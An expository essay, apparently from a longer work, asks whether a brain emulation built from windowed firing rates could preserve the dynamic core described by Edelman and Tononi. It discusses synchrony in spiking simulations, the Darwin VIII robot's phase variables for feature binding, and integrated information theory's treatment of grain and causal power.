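The model no longer includes synchrony, but it still gives exactly the right rate for B. B fires at 12 spikes per second when A fires at 20, and at 48 when A fires at 60. Jittering A's spikes in the original system would reduce B's rate, showing that B depends on synchrony. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that a rate model couldn't reproduce B's normal behaviour.

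Suppose A always fires at 20 spikes per second, but its synchrony is sometimes 0.1 and sometimes 0.3. B fires at 12 spikes per second in the first case and 16 in the second. No function of A's rate alone can give both rates for B. A modeller who fitted the gain to the average would predict 14 every time and be off by 2 spikes per second in both cases.

So a gain can replace synchrony if the firing rates determine how much synchrony there is, but it can fail if synchrony varies independently of the rates and the receiving groups respond to that variation.

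Li and colleagues' simulations show how easily this failure can happen. Their three networks each had 300 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons, with the same connection strengths and the same external drive. The main difference was the average time a spike from one excitatory neuron took to affect another, which was 4 ms in the least synchronous network, 2 ms in the next, and 1.3 ms in the most synchronous. These small differences were enough to shift the firing from nearly uniform in the first network to strong gamma-like bursts in the third.

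Li and colleagues compared the networks with simple rate models that received the same average input but treated it as arriving evenly over time. Their main rate model included a refractory period, the pause after a spike during which a neuron does not respond to its input. Under strong drive, this model predicted too high a rate for the excitatory neurons in the least synchronous network and too low a rate for those in the most synchronous one. It had no variable for the delays that distinguished the networks, so it made the same prediction for all three. Adjusting the gains could have fitted the model to any one network, but not to all three at once.

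Their analysis also explains why timing can alter a long-run average. A neuron's firing rate depends on when its input arrives as well as on the total, partly because of the refractory period. In a synchronous burst, many spikes arrive just after the receiving neuron has fired, so they have no effect. In the most synchronous network, this made inhibitory neurons lose an additional 22% of their excitatory input from the network, compared with 14.5% for excitatory neurons. Both also lost some of their inhibitory input, which partly compensated. If inhibitory neurons fire twice as fast as excitatory ones, which is within the range in these simulations, the figures imply that their net loss was about seven times that of the excitatory neurons. This weakened inhibition, so the excitatory neurons fired faster than the rate model predicted.

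Adding random fluctuations to the input improved the predictions. A model in which each neuron received irregular input at the right average rates closely matched the least synchronous network, but its rates were still too low for the other two. Its fluctuations were independent, so they didn't include the bursts.

A general correction for synchrony would be hard to find. *Firing rate and spatial correlation in a stochastic neural field model* (2018) compared similar rate models with five networks, and the version with a refractory period erred in the opposite direction, predicting too high a rate when synchrony was strong. Li and colleagues also say they don't know whether synchrony always raises firing rates.

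In a brain, synchrony can change without a matching change in firing rates. Tononi and colleagues note that cutting the fibres between a cat's hemispheres disrupts synchrony but leaves the activation of the neuronal groups intact, and that something similar happens in cats with a squint. In the auditory cortex, a sound can change both the rates of neurons and the correlations between them, but if the sound continues, the change in rates often fades while the change in correlations persists.

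Independent variation doesn't always cause errors, though. *Population rate codes carried by mean, fluctuation and synchrony of neuronal firings* (2008) notes that greater synchrony in the input raises firing rates in standard spiking models, but that some experiments found changes in synchrony without a change in rate. One explanation is that long-range connections keep a constant ratio of excitation to inhibition, so synchrony strengthens both and the effects cancel. A rate model of such a circuit could omit synchrony and still predict the rates correctly.

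Where the effects don't cancel, the modeller can add a variable instead of simulating spikes. *Population rate codes* describes a group by its mean activity, its fluctuations and its synchrony. *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* describes an extension of rate models that also tracks how irregularly neurons fire. Later models give each group a phase as well as a rate. These models all have state variables besides firing rates, so defending them means conceding that rates alone aren't enough. But they still require much less computation than simulating every spike.

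Sometimes the best thing to add to a firing-rate model is whatever controls the timing of spikes. *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness* builds a firing-rate model of the thalamus from the properties of single cells, including the mechanisms that produce bursts. Acetylcholine switches thalamic cells between steady firing and bursting, and the model represents how this changes the whole population's response. One rate-based model can therefore cover both waking and sleep if it includes the level of acetylcholine. The same approach might work for synchrony, because Tononi and colleagues expect the brain's neuromodulatory systems, which release chemicals such as acetylcholine, to affect how readily neurons synchronize.

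Even a perfect gain may not restore the dependence that the core's measures detect. In the example with A and B, the substitution gives B the right rate but doesn't capture how A's neurons vary together from one millisecond to the next, so integration computed at that resolution could still be far too low. *Practical Approximation Method for Firing Rate Models of Coupled Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the simplest rate models calculate averages as if there were no fluctuations, and offers a way to estimate the variances and correlations too. Someone emulating the system would have to fit those as well as the averages to get the right core.

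### One extra spike among a million neurons

Eleven years after the jitter test, Edelman returned to the subject with a much larger simulation, described in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008). The model combined the long-range wiring of a human brain with the local circuitry of cat cortex and the firing patterns of rat neurons. It had a million spiking neurons of 22 types and almost half a billion synapses. A cluster of 60 processors took a minute to simulate one second of activity.

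Izhikevich and Edelman ran the model without noise or outside input, then ran it again from the same starting point with one extra spike in one neuron. The two runs looked alike at first, but within half a second their activity was completely different and the change had reached every neuron. On average, the overall electrical activity took 400 ms to diverge by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and neither the neuron's type nor its location made a significant difference.

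This sensitivity to a single spike would be a problem for spiking emulations as well as rate emulations. A rate emulation couldn't register one spike among the roughly one million that the network's neurons would fire in 400 ms, at two to three spikes per second each. But a spiking emulation that got one spike wrong would also diverge from the original, and a real brain couldn't be made to repeat itself either, since real neurons are noisy. If the core depended on the exact sequence of individual spikes, no feasible emulation would have the right core.

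The theory requires an emulation to reproduce how groups interact and the range of patterns that results, but not the exact sequence of patterns. Two runs of a brain model could pass through different patterns of activity and still have equally integrated and varied cores, just as two runs of a weather model can produce rain on different days and still make the region equally rainy. Izhikevich and Edelman say that it isn't clear how to interpret the sensitivity.

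Adding a spike also doesn't test timing, because it changes the number of spikes. Lumer's jitter kept that number constant and tested whether the responses differed systematically. For an emulator, a systematic change in rates and selectivity is much more worrying than the later, more dramatic finding of unpredictability.

In the 2008 model, some inhibitory cells generated strong local rhythms at 40–50 Hz, but their phases differed from place to place, so they cancelled almost completely when averaged over an area about a centimetre across. An emulation with 1 ms steps could still miss these rhythms if each of its variables covered too much cortex.

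Learning in the model also depended on spike timing. Each excitatory synapse became stronger or weaker according to whether the sending neuron fired before or after the part of the neuron that received the signal. At first, the network soon fell silent, however many spikes Izhikevich and Edelman used to start it. They then added random releases of neurotransmitter at every synapse, about one per second, and let the synapses adjust for 30 minutes of simulated time. When they turned the random releases off, the network stayed active by itself.

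Izhikevich and Edelman attribute this to connections that favour time-locked firing, in which neurons fire at fixed delays from one another, not necessarily simultaneously. A variable for synchrony could miss such patterns, and so could a group's population rate if only a few of its neurons took part.

An emulation copied from an adult brain would start with connections that spike timing had already shaped. But brains keep learning, and a windowed rate doesn't record which of two neurons fired first. Without some substitute for that information, an emulation could gradually lose the right interactions among its groups as its connections changed.

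## Models that give each neuronal group a firing rate and a phase

Most of the simulations that Edelman's group built were much smaller than the million-neuron model, and some had no spikes. In two of the models without spikes, both models of vision, each unit had a firing rate and a phase, a number indicating when the unit was active relative to others.

### From oscillating groups to a phase variable

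The idea grew out of simulations that Edelman reviews in *Neural Darwinism* (1993). In the first, from 1989, Olaf Sporns and colleagues simulated groups of neurons that oscillated in response to moving bars. Reentry made the groups' oscillations coherent, and this coherence distinguished one object from two. Groups that responded to different parts of one long bar became correlated, but the correlations between distant groups disappeared when two short bars moved in line at the same speed with a gap between them.

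A 1991 model separated two overlapping patterns of bars that moved in different directions. Edelman shows 20 ms of its activity in steps of 1 ms. For the first 10 ms, most of the active groups respond to the pattern moving right. Then they fall silent, and the groups that respond to the other pattern become active. An average over the full 20 ms would erase this alternation. The correlations depended on reentry and vanished when the modellers disrupted the connections.

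The 1991 model tracked timing by simulating tens of thousands of individual cells millisecond by millisecond, which took a lot of computation. The next model, described in *Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1992), instead used a phase variable to represent short-term correlations, so that units with similar phases counted as firing together. It simulated nine visual areas, divided into streams for form, colour and motion, and is the simulation whose task was to find a red cross.

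The 1992 model could distinguish two or more objects in a scene wherever they were. It also learned to make simulated eye movements towards preferred objects, according to Seth, McKinstry and colleagues in *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*. They note that its task was rather easy, because the objects came from a small set and were all the same size.

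### Four active units and two possible scenes

Suppose a simple visual system has four units, one each for red, green, diamonds and squares, which respond to those features anywhere in view. A red diamond and a green square shown together activate all four units. A green diamond and a red square would activate the same units at the same rates, so the rates don't show which colour goes with which shape.

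Phases can show it. Here the units for one object share a phase, and the units for the other object are half a cycle away:

| Unit | Rate in both scenes | Phase: red diamond, green square | Phase: green diamond, red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High | 0° | 0° |
| Green | High | 180° | 180° |
| Diamond | High | 0° | 180° |
| Square | High | 180° | 0° |

Only the differences between phases matter, so adding 90° to every phase in a column would not change the pairings. If the two scenes are equally likely, the rates provide no information about which one is present, and the phases provide one bit.

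Isbister, Eguchi and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach to solving the feature-binding problem in primate vision*, trace this kind of example to Frank Rosenblatt, who used a triangle and a square in two possible positions. Christoph von der Malsburg later called the resulting confusion the "superposition catastrophe". The binding problem is the general difficulty of working out which features belong together.

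### How a unit in Darwin VIII gets its phase

Edelman's group extended the approach to a physical robot, Darwin VIII, which had wheels, a camera and two microphones. *Visual binding through reentrant connectivity and dynamic synchronization in a brain-based device* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2004) introduced the robot. A patent, *Mobile brain-based device for use in a real world environment* (Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, 2009), gives the fullest technical description.

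Darwin VIII's simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. Each unit represented the average activity of roughly 100 neurons over about 100 ms. Its rate ranged from 0 to 1, and its phase was one of 32 bins arranged in a circle. For most connections, the input that unit *i* receives in bin *b* has this form:

*D*ᵢ(*b*) = Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ *f*(*b* − *p*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit *j*, *s*ⱼ is that unit's rate, and *p*ⱼ is its phase. The function *f* is a bell-shaped curve about five bins wide, so a unit has most of its influence in bins close to its own phase. In each cycle, the program updates a unit as follows:

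1. It adds up the unit's inputs in every bin and subtracts a threshold.
2. It picks a new phase at random, favouring the bins with the most input left. If no input exceeds the threshold, every phase is equally likely.
3. It calculates the unit's new rate from the input in the chosen bin, with some carry-over from the previous rate.

Phase therefore affects how strongly units influence one another. The example could include a fifth unit, with inputs from the red and diamond units that each peak at 0.3. Its threshold would be 0.45, the value Darwin VIII used in two of its visual areas. When the scene contains a red diamond, the two inputs have the same phase and their sum peaks at 0.6. This exceeds the threshold, so the fifth unit becomes active and takes on a similar phase.

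When the scene contains a green diamond and a red square, the same two inputs arrive half a cycle apart. Neither exceeds the threshold, so the program picks a phase at random. About two-thirds of the possible phases lie outside both peaks, where the unit gets very little input. A unit that only added up firing rates would receive 0.6 in both scenes.

The camera supplied none of these phases, and connections from the first visual area to the second transmitted only the strength of a signal, so any agreement in phase had to develop inside the network. Seth and colleagues demonstrate this with three units. Two receive steady input and excite the third, and reentrant connections join all three. Their phases converge within ten cycles, but not if the reentrant connections are removed.

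The connections that could learn became stronger when the units they joined were in phase and weaker when they weren't. In the three-unit network, the connections to the third unit nearly doubled in strength over 1,000 cycles. Without reentry, they fell to about a tenth of their original strength.

One simulation cycle of Darwin VIII took about 100 ms of real time. Ten cycles therefore take a second, which is longer than the few hundred milliseconds that the dynamic core hypothesis allows for integration. A signal and the return signal each take one cycle, so only one exchange fits into 200 ms. This makes Darwin VIII a poor model of how quickly a core forms.

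Seth and colleagues don't assign a duration to a full phase cycle, and they warn against reading phase as a sign of regular oscillations. If a cycle represented the 100 ms covered by a unit's rate, each phase bin would be about 3 ms wide. The time covered by a unit's rate was also only approximate. In a supplement to a 2007 article on such robots, Edelman describes each unit as representing about 100 neurons over roughly 200 ms.

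### Finding the red diamond

Darwin VIII explored an enclosure with pairs of coloured shapes on two opposite walls. If its target was a red diamond, one wall had a red diamond and a red square, and the other had a red diamond and a green diamond. Darwin VIII therefore needed both colour and shape to identify the target.

During training, the robot sometimes broke an infrared beam near the shapes, which set off a tone from a speaker on the target's side. The robot had a built-in tendency to turn towards the tone. The tone also activated a simulated reward system, which strengthened connections from units in phase with it. Training lasted 10,000 cycles, or 15 to 20 minutes, and included about 24 approaches to the shapes.

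Seth and colleagues then turned off the speakers and let the robot explore for another 15,000 cycles. They tested three "subjects", which had the same body but different random connections, with each of the four shapes as the target. The subjects learned to prefer their targets in all 12 combinations. As they approached a pair, they kept the target in the centre of the camera's view more than 80% of the time, even though its apparent size and position changed.

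The phases behaved much as they do in the two-object example. When a red diamond and a red square were both in view, the units for red split into two sets with different phases. One set was in phase with the units for diagonal lines, which respond to the diamond, and the other with the units for horizontal lines, which respond to the square. This split requires more than one red unit, because a unit has only one phase at a time. Darwin VIII had 300 units for red in the area where the split appeared, each responding to a different part of the scene.

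In that area, the average rates were almost identical for the target (0.829) and the distractor (0.823). In the area that steered the robot, they differed much more, at 0.626 for the target and 0.398 for the distractor. The target also activated 19% of the steering units, and the distractor 11%.

The wheels responded only to the location and activity level of units in the steering area, so that area had to contain a difference in activity. Two sets of units with equal rates would have pulled the robot equally in both directions, even if their phases differed. Seth and colleagues conclude that the task needed synchrony to keep the objects distinct and changes in firing rate to favour one of them.

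### Cutting reentry

To test whether reentry mattered, Seth and colleagues removed many of the excitatory reentrant connections between areas, leaving a mostly one-way visual system. Some subjects lost the connections only after training, and others lacked them throughout. Both groups tracked targets significantly worse than intact subjects.

The phases in different areas also became less similar. The median correlation was 0.36 in intact subjects, 0.21 in those that lost the connections after training, and 0.17 in those that never had them. The reward system had stayed in phase with the target in an intact subject, but now it alternated between two states.

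This is good evidence that reentry contributed to the robot's performance, but much weaker evidence that phase did, because the reentrant connections carried rates as well as phases. A reentrant signal could increase the activity of a unit that was already active, so removing the connections also removed a way for one area to strengthen particular responses in another. Seth and colleagues amplified the output of two visual areas to make up for the lost activity, but a general boost can't restore the extra activity reentry would have given specific units.

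The fall in phase correlations is also inconclusive. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* found in a different model that one area driving another could be enough to produce high phase coherence between them. Cutting a connection might therefore reduce both coherence and performance, even if coherence didn't contribute to performance.

A more direct test would keep every connection and scramble only the phases. Before each update, the program could shuffle phases among the active units in each area, leaving their current rates unchanged. If the robot then lost its target, the phases must have mattered. This test would parallel the jitter experiment, which left the connections in place and moved only the spikes.

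### Solving the two-object problem without phase

Firing rates can also distinguish a red diamond from a green square if the system has different units or processes the objects differently. One solution is to have a separate unit for each combination of features, such as one that responds only to red diamonds and another that responds only to green squares. Singer describes how the brain could build such units by having neurons for features that often occur together connect to the same target cell.

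The drawback is the number of units. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten directions of movement require 30 units if each responds to one feature, but 1,000 if each responds to one combination. A brain could still have units for common combinations and use some other method for unusual ones.

This solution might need precise timing anyway. Isbister and colleagues favour "binding neurons", which learn to represent the relationship between a feature and the object it belongs to. In their simulations, these neurons develop in a spiking network with delays of several milliseconds and learning that depends on the order in which spikes arrive. They also report that a realistic variety of delays makes synchrony harder to achieve. This difficulty did not arise in Darwin VIII, because every signal took exactly one cycle.

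A second solution is a spatial map. If the units for red and for diamonds are both active on the left, and those for green and squares are both active on the right, their positions show which features belong together. This fails when objects overlap, as the two moving patterns did in the 1991 model, but the shapes on Darwin VIII's walls were side by side.

Darwin VIII had maps of visual position. Its colour and shape areas were mostly connected at matching positions, which helped units responding to the same object acquire the same phase. Position therefore helped to bind colour to shape, and the phases carried that binding to areas without a detailed map. A robot that used only firing rates might have managed the task by using the maps more directly.

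This is also a reason to doubt that phase alone can explain binding. A shared phase marks red and diamond as belonging together, but something else has to determine which units share it. Shadlen and Movshon (1999) called the theory that synchrony "tags" an object's features "at best incomplete" as a solution to the binding problem.

The third solution is to attend to one object at a time. Attention could raise the red and diamond units to a rate of 1 while the green and square units stay at 0.6, and then do the reverse. Features of the same object would then share a rate that differs from the other object's. *Solving the binding problem* (Roelfsema, 2023) defends a view of this kind, in which neurons form an assembly by increasing their firing rates and don't need to oscillate or synchronize. This view fits Roelfsema's earlier finding that shared changes in rate, but not synchrony, matched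 how monkeys grouped contours.

Attending to objects in turn takes time, though. Isbister and colleagues object to the version in which a single spotlight of attention moves from place to place, because it predicts a clear division between one-at-a-time and simultaneous processing, which visual search experiments didn't find. But their objection doesn't rule out every way of marking an object with higher firing rates.

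Because there are three alternatives, a firing-rate emulation might still be able to bind features. It would need to copy whichever solution the brain uses. If the brain uses timing, an emulation that records only windowed rates will fail where the other solutions don't apply.

### Leaving out spikes but keeping timing

Darwin VIII did not simulate spikes, but it was not strictly a firing-rate emulation, because it also gave each neuronal group a phase, which represented the timing of the group's activity. A model that records only each group's average rate over 100 ms leaves out both spikes and timing.

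The second omission can greatly change the core's measures. Suppose that two units have constant firing rates and always have the same phase, which moves unpredictably among the 32 bins. Their integration is zero when calculated from their rates but log₂ 32, or 5 bits, when calculated from their phases.

Storing a phase adds only one number per unit to the firing rate. With two numbers for each unit, Darwin VIII represented about 5.3 million neurons using roughly 107,000 numbers. An emulation that tracked each group's instantaneous population rate wouldn't need a separate phase, since the times of the peaks would show which groups were active together, but it would have to update every group about once a millisecond. Phases are useful mainly because they make such frequent updates unnecessary.

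Phases also suit the scenes Singer describes, in which the same neurons synchronize for one contour and split into separate sets for two. An emulation with phases doesn't need a new grouping for each scene, because its units can change phase. With a curve five bins wide, about six sets of units can fit with little overlap. However, neighbouring neurons that respond to different contours would still need to be in different units, because neurons in the same unit share its phase.

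A single phase also leaves out how tightly a group's spikes cluster. A hundred neurons could fire within 1 ms or spread their spikes over 10 ms, and the unit would have the same rate and phase in both cases. If the receiving neurons respond only to tight volleys, the emulation would need a third number for each group to represent the spread.

Edelman and his coauthors on Darwin VIII thought that this much detail was unnecessary for binding. They accepted that some interactions between neurons require precise spike timing, but predicted that synchrony between groups may be enough to bind sensory features, even if individual neurons don't fire at exactly the same time. As evidence, they cited their research group's MEG study of binocular rivalry, which fits the prediction but couldn't show whether individual neurons were synchronized too.

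The prediction is also about binding, and a robot that picks out red diamonds need not have a dynamic core. A further question is whether a stored phase could substitute for the physical relation between groups that fire together. But Edelman was clearly willing to model reentry without spikes, and in these two models a phase represented which groups were active together.

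## What must be real in the emulator: Edelman's and Tononi's answers

In Darwin VIII, two units were in phase when the computer had stored similar numbers for them. Nothing in the machine had to happen at the same moment, and a processor could update thousands of other units between updating those two. That is fine for modelling how features bind, but anyone who thinks a machine could realize a dynamic core has to say what must physically happen inside it. Edelman and Tononi devised the theory together but ended up with very different answers.

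### Edelman's conscious artifact

Edelman and Tononi stressed that the core is a process, not a thing or a place. According to *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling*, they define the core by how neurons interact, not by where the neurons are, how they connect or how active they are. Edelman therefore treated high complexity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. A national power grid might be highly complex if its regions fluctuate partly together and partly independently, but that alone wouldn't be a reason to think it was conscious.

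Edelman did think that people could build a conscious machine, which he called a conscious artifact. Krichmar (2021), in *Gerald Edelman's Steps Toward a Conscious Artifact*, recalls a meeting in 2006 at which Edelman announced that the time had come to try. He listed ten steps:

1. a reentrant architecture
2. a thalamocortical system
3. value systems, which signal things like reward and fear and so guide learning
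4. a body
5. motor control
6. learning and memory that generalize to new tasks
7. communication
8. thought
9. language
10. "kindergarten", a period of teaching

No step on Krichmar's list mentions spikes or their timing, though Krichmar worked from a single page of notes and warns that the memories are 15 years old. The research Krichmar cites as progress also doesn't settle whether the emulator needs spikes. The models cited under reentry include Darwin VIII, which had no spikes, while those under the thalamocortical system include Lumer's simulations and the million-neuron model, which did.

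In *Biology of Consciousness*, Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) wrote that there was now enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. White (2016), writing with the roboticist Jun Tani, quotes the details. The artifact would be a "brain-based device", a robot controlled by a simulated brain, and it might need far fewer neurons than a real brain to have a particular mental ability, such as imagery. The blog Conscious Entities notes that one possible benchmark was mentally rotating an image.

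Edelman's group later built a robot to do this. *Imagery May Arise from Associations Formed through Sensory Experience* (McKinstry, Fleischer and colleagues, 2016) describes a humanoid robot that watched an object rotate and learned the resulting sequence of activity in its simulated visual system. After a brief look at the object standing still, it could regenerate a similar sequence by itself. Its simulated neurons produced spikes, but its success doesn't show that a model without spikes would have failed, and nobody seems to have built one for comparison.

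Edelman said more about how to recognize a conscious artifact than about how to build one. In *Conscious artifacts*, an interview recorded in 2005, he said that the artifact would need something equivalent to language to report its experience. Its body would differ from ours, so its consciousness would too, and it might divide up the world in unfamiliar ways. In *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), he said that scientists should keep changing their tests without telling the artifact what they were testing.

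Edelman also told Kruglinski that he wouldn't try to emulate a living species, because the artifact wouldn't be alive. He therefore never meant his requirements to apply to a brain emulation.

Edelman made his most direct remarks on spikes in the same interview. He was proud that his group's equations produced simulated spikes that an expert couldn't tell from real ones. But the feature he singled out as necessary for a conscious artifact was that the million-neuron model stayed active without any input, so that the brain was "already speaking to itself". A suitable firing-rate model can also stay active without input.

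### Would the right interactions be enough?

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on what the parts of a system do, not on what they are made of. In a passage from *The Remembered Present* that Fehlinger quotes, Edelman did not fully endorse this view. He expected "severe (but not unique) constraints" on the design of any conscious artifact, because brain function seems to depend on the chemistry of synapses and on intricate anatomy that varies randomly from one brain to another. "Not unique" implies that more than one design could meet the constraints. He didn't say whether a design would need spikes to meet them.

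This allows two readings of the theory. On the functionalist reading, a firing-rate emulation has a core if its groups affect one another as the brain's groups do. On the biological reading, spike timing is part of the process, so a system without spikes has at best something that resembles a core.

The two readings disagree about what an interaction is. Suppose a volley from group A makes group B fire 5 ms later, and an emulation reproduces this exactly with population rates. A functionalist would say the interaction is B's activity jumping 5 ms after A's, which the emulation has. On the biological reading, the interaction consists of many separate spikes reaching B's neurons before the effect of the earliest has faded, and the emulation replaces these spikes with a multiplication.

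Anyone who holds the biological reading must explain why an emulator has to reproduce spikes but not the ion channels that spikes depend on, or the movements of molecules that the channels depend on. If an emulator may replace the channels with equations because only their effects on the neuron matter, the same argument seems to apply to spikes. A defender could answer that the theory is about interactions between elements, and that spikes carry signals between neurons while channels act within one. I think this is the best answer available, but the theory's usual elements are groups of neurons, so by the same logic the timing of spikes within a group would also be an internal detail.

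The functionalist reading has the opposite problem, because it needs a reason to exclude much larger units. A model with one variable for each of the brain's four main lobes might reproduce how the lobes affect one another, but it would be odd to credit it with a core. The theory does exclude this model, because a core needs an enormous repertoire of patterns and four variables that can each be high or low have only 16.

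Edelman's statements fit the functionalist reading better. He was prepared to call a nonliving machine conscious, and he expected a simulated brain to control it. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a core needs real spikes, though it might still need simulated ones. The functionalist reading only helps an emulation that gets the interactions right, and the jitter test makes it doubtful that an emulation using windowed rates does.

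White discusses the philosopher Piotr Boltuc, who thinks that a machine could be conscious. But Boltuc considers it very unlikely that consciousness is merely a feature of a program, because a program modelling a biological system is not that system. Tononi reached a similar conclusion through a more mathematical argument.

### From observed dependence to causal power

Tononi published the first full version of integrated information theory in 2004. *Consciousness, information integration, and the brain* (Tononi, 2005) explains how the theory measures integration. Unlike the original measures of the dynamic core, this measure depends on how the parts of a system can affect one another when disturbed.

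The basic quantity is effective information. For two parts of a system, A and B, it is:

*EI*(A → B) = *MI*(A with maximum entropy; B)

To calculate it, a researcher would replace A's outputs with random noise in which every possible pattern is equally likely, then work out how much information B's responses share with that noise. The noise is independent of everything else, so any shared information must come from A's effects on B. The result covers all the effects A could have on B, including those of patterns that A rarely or never produces by itself.

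The researcher would then do the same from B to A and add the two results. A system can be split into two parts in many ways. Its integrated information, Φ, is the effective information across its weakest split, the one with the least effective information after a correction for the sizes of the parts. A set of elements with a Φ above zero forms a "complex", unless it belongs to a larger set with a higher Φ. Complexes play the role that functional clusters played in the earlier theory.

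Tononi's example of a system without integration is the sensor of a digital camera. A million photodiodes that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but changing one photodiode does not affect the others, so Φ is zero.

The new definition removes some of the old difficulties for an emulation. Two groups that share a driver but don't affect each other have no effective information between them. An emulation whose rates have settled can still have a high Φ, because the researcher's noise supplies the variation.

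Tononi's example of an element is also encouraging for rate modellers. He describes a group of locally connected neurons, such as a minicolumn, that can be at any of several firing levels, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds. These levels are effectively windowed firing rates. However, Tononi was describing an extremely simplified system, and assumed these elements without showing they were the right ones. He also cites evidence that a sensory experience takes at least 100–200 ms to stabilize and that a single conscious moment can't last longer than 2–3 seconds, but those limits don't determine what time step to use when calculating Φ.

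### Four states or two

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi took up this problem in 2013, in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. They argued that a coarse description of a system can have more effective information than a detailed one. A system with only four states shows how. The table gives the probability of each next state:

| Current state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
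|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system either moves at random among the first three states or stays in state 4 forever. Someone who only watched it would find no dependence between one state and the next, because each move among the first three states is independent of the last, and in state 4 the state never changes.

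To find the effective information, we set the system to each of the four states equally often:

1. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, so its entropy is 2 bits.
2. Three-quarters of the time, we have put the system in one of the first three states, and knowing which one still leaves log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the next state. The rest of the time, no uncertainty remains. The average is 1.19 bits.
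3. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Now we merge the first three states into one, called "moving", and call state 4 "still". If we set the system to each of these two states equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit. Each state always leads to itself, so knowing the current state leaves no uncertainty about the next, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description ignores differences among the first three states, but those differences don't affect what happens next.

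The same reasoning applies to time. Suppose a neuronal group can fire a volley in either, both or neither of two 5 ms steps. If it fires at all during these 10 ms, it also fires during the next 10 ms, with a pattern chosen at random from the three that include a volley. If it is silent, it stays silent. The four patterns behave like the four states, so distinguishing them all gives 0.81 bits, and recording only whether the group fired gives 1 bit.

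A description that uses only the latest 5 ms step does much worse. If we set the four patterns equally often, the last step of one 10 ms period shares only 0.08 bits with the first step of the next. The description leaves out a volley in the earlier step, which still affects what comes next, perhaps through a voltage that has not yet decayed.

Whether a group fired at all in 10 ms is a crude windowed rate, so a windowed rate can be the description with the most causal power. But if each of the four patterns always led to an exact copy of itself, distinguishing them would give 2 bits, while merging the three active patterns would still give 1, so the windowed rate would be the wrong description. The choice of description depends on whether differences in timing have different effects. In Lumer's simulations they did, at least for synchrony within 4 ms, which counts against a very long time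 step for that model.

In 2016, Hoel, Albantakis, William Marshall and Tononi found that integrated information, like effective information, can be higher for larger units and longer time steps. Integrated information theory now treats the grain with the most integrated information as the real one. Nobody has done the calculation for a brain, because there are far too many possible disturbances to try.

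The measure has since changed. *System Integrated Information* (2022) and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) set out a version that measures a system's causal power over itself in its current state. It is the smaller of two values, one for what could have brought that state about and one for what the state can lead to.

Marshall, Graham Findlay, Albantakis and Tononi then returned to the question of grain in a 2024 preprint, *Intrinsic Units*. They added the condition that several small parts can form one larger unit only if together they are an integrated whole. A neuron or a tightly connected group of neurons might qualify, but an arbitrary collection of neurons would not.

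*Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), which builds on this work, describes a trade-off between having many states available and making a specific one more likely. A perfectly predictable description is therefore not necessarily the best. The four-state example shows why a coarse grain can have more causal power, but its numbers would be different under the current version of the theory.

### Who chooses the grain?

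Seth and Edelman objected that measures of this kind depend on a subjective choice of grain, meaning what counts as an element and how long each time step lasts. For the four-state system, one scientist could report 0.81 bits and another 1 bit. This is awkward if the number is meant to measure consciousness, since how conscious someone is shouldn't depend on a scientist's preferences.

The reply is that no one has to choose the grain, because the rule selects the one with the greatest value. Each grain gives its own value, but which grain gives the highest is a fact about the system.

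This answers part of the objection, but the result still depends on how we weight the disturbances. When we set the merged system to "moving" half the time, we in effect set each of the first three states a sixth of the time and state 4 half the time. If we disturb the detailed system in those proportions, its information is also exactly 1 bit. So the coarse description had more information because it gave state 4 more weight. Giving every state at a given grain equal weight is a natural rule, since it favours none of them, but it is an assumption of the theory, not something anyone has measured.

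In *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, Moyal, Fekete and Shimon Edelman (not Gerald) (2019) treat grain differently. They propose that experience is a system's path through a set of coarse-grained states, and that the system's own dynamics determine the boundaries between those states. The boundary between "moving" and "still" partly meets this requirement, because the system never blurs it. But if a system never crossed a boundary, its experience would never change. Moyal and colleagues think the waking brain does cross such boundaries, because its activity often consists of coordinated patterns separated by abrupt, large-scale transitions.

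They don't insist on one correct grain, since both brain activity and experience have structure at several scales. They also suggest that researchers could look for the coarse states in spikes or in local field potentials, which combine the activity of many neurons. A model without spikes could therefore have the right coarse states, as long as small differences in spike timing didn't move the brain from one state to another.

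Moyal and colleagues say that a biological and an artificial network with identical transitions between states could have identical experiences, but they exclude ordinary digital computers. In their view, people decide by convention what a voltage in a computer's memory stands for, whereas experience has to belong to the system itself. A functionalist could answer that the stored values in a running emulation affect one another however anyone interprets them.

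### Why a rate program would still fail on Tononi's theory

On Tononi and Koch's (2015) theory, a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it ran a faithful simulation of the human brain. So even if someone calculated that causal power in a human brain was greatest for neuronal groups in steps of 100 ms, using exactly those groups and steps in a program would not make it conscious.

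The theory applies to the physical parts of the computer, not to the groups that its program describes. To update group B, a processor reads A's rate from memory, multiplies it by the strength of the connection, adds the result to a total, and eventually stores a new rate for B. The memory cells that hold A's rate don't act directly on the ones that hold B's. A conventional computer uses the same few circuits to handle one pair of groups after another, while in a brain huge numbers of connections carry signals between groups at the same time. The pattern of physical causes in the computer is therefore nothing like the pattern in the brain it simulates.

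One could object that we could also use a coarser grain for the computer. Changing A's stored rate does change B's over one complete update of the program. If we took the stored rates as the units and a complete update as the time step, the computer's causal structure would look much more like the brain's.

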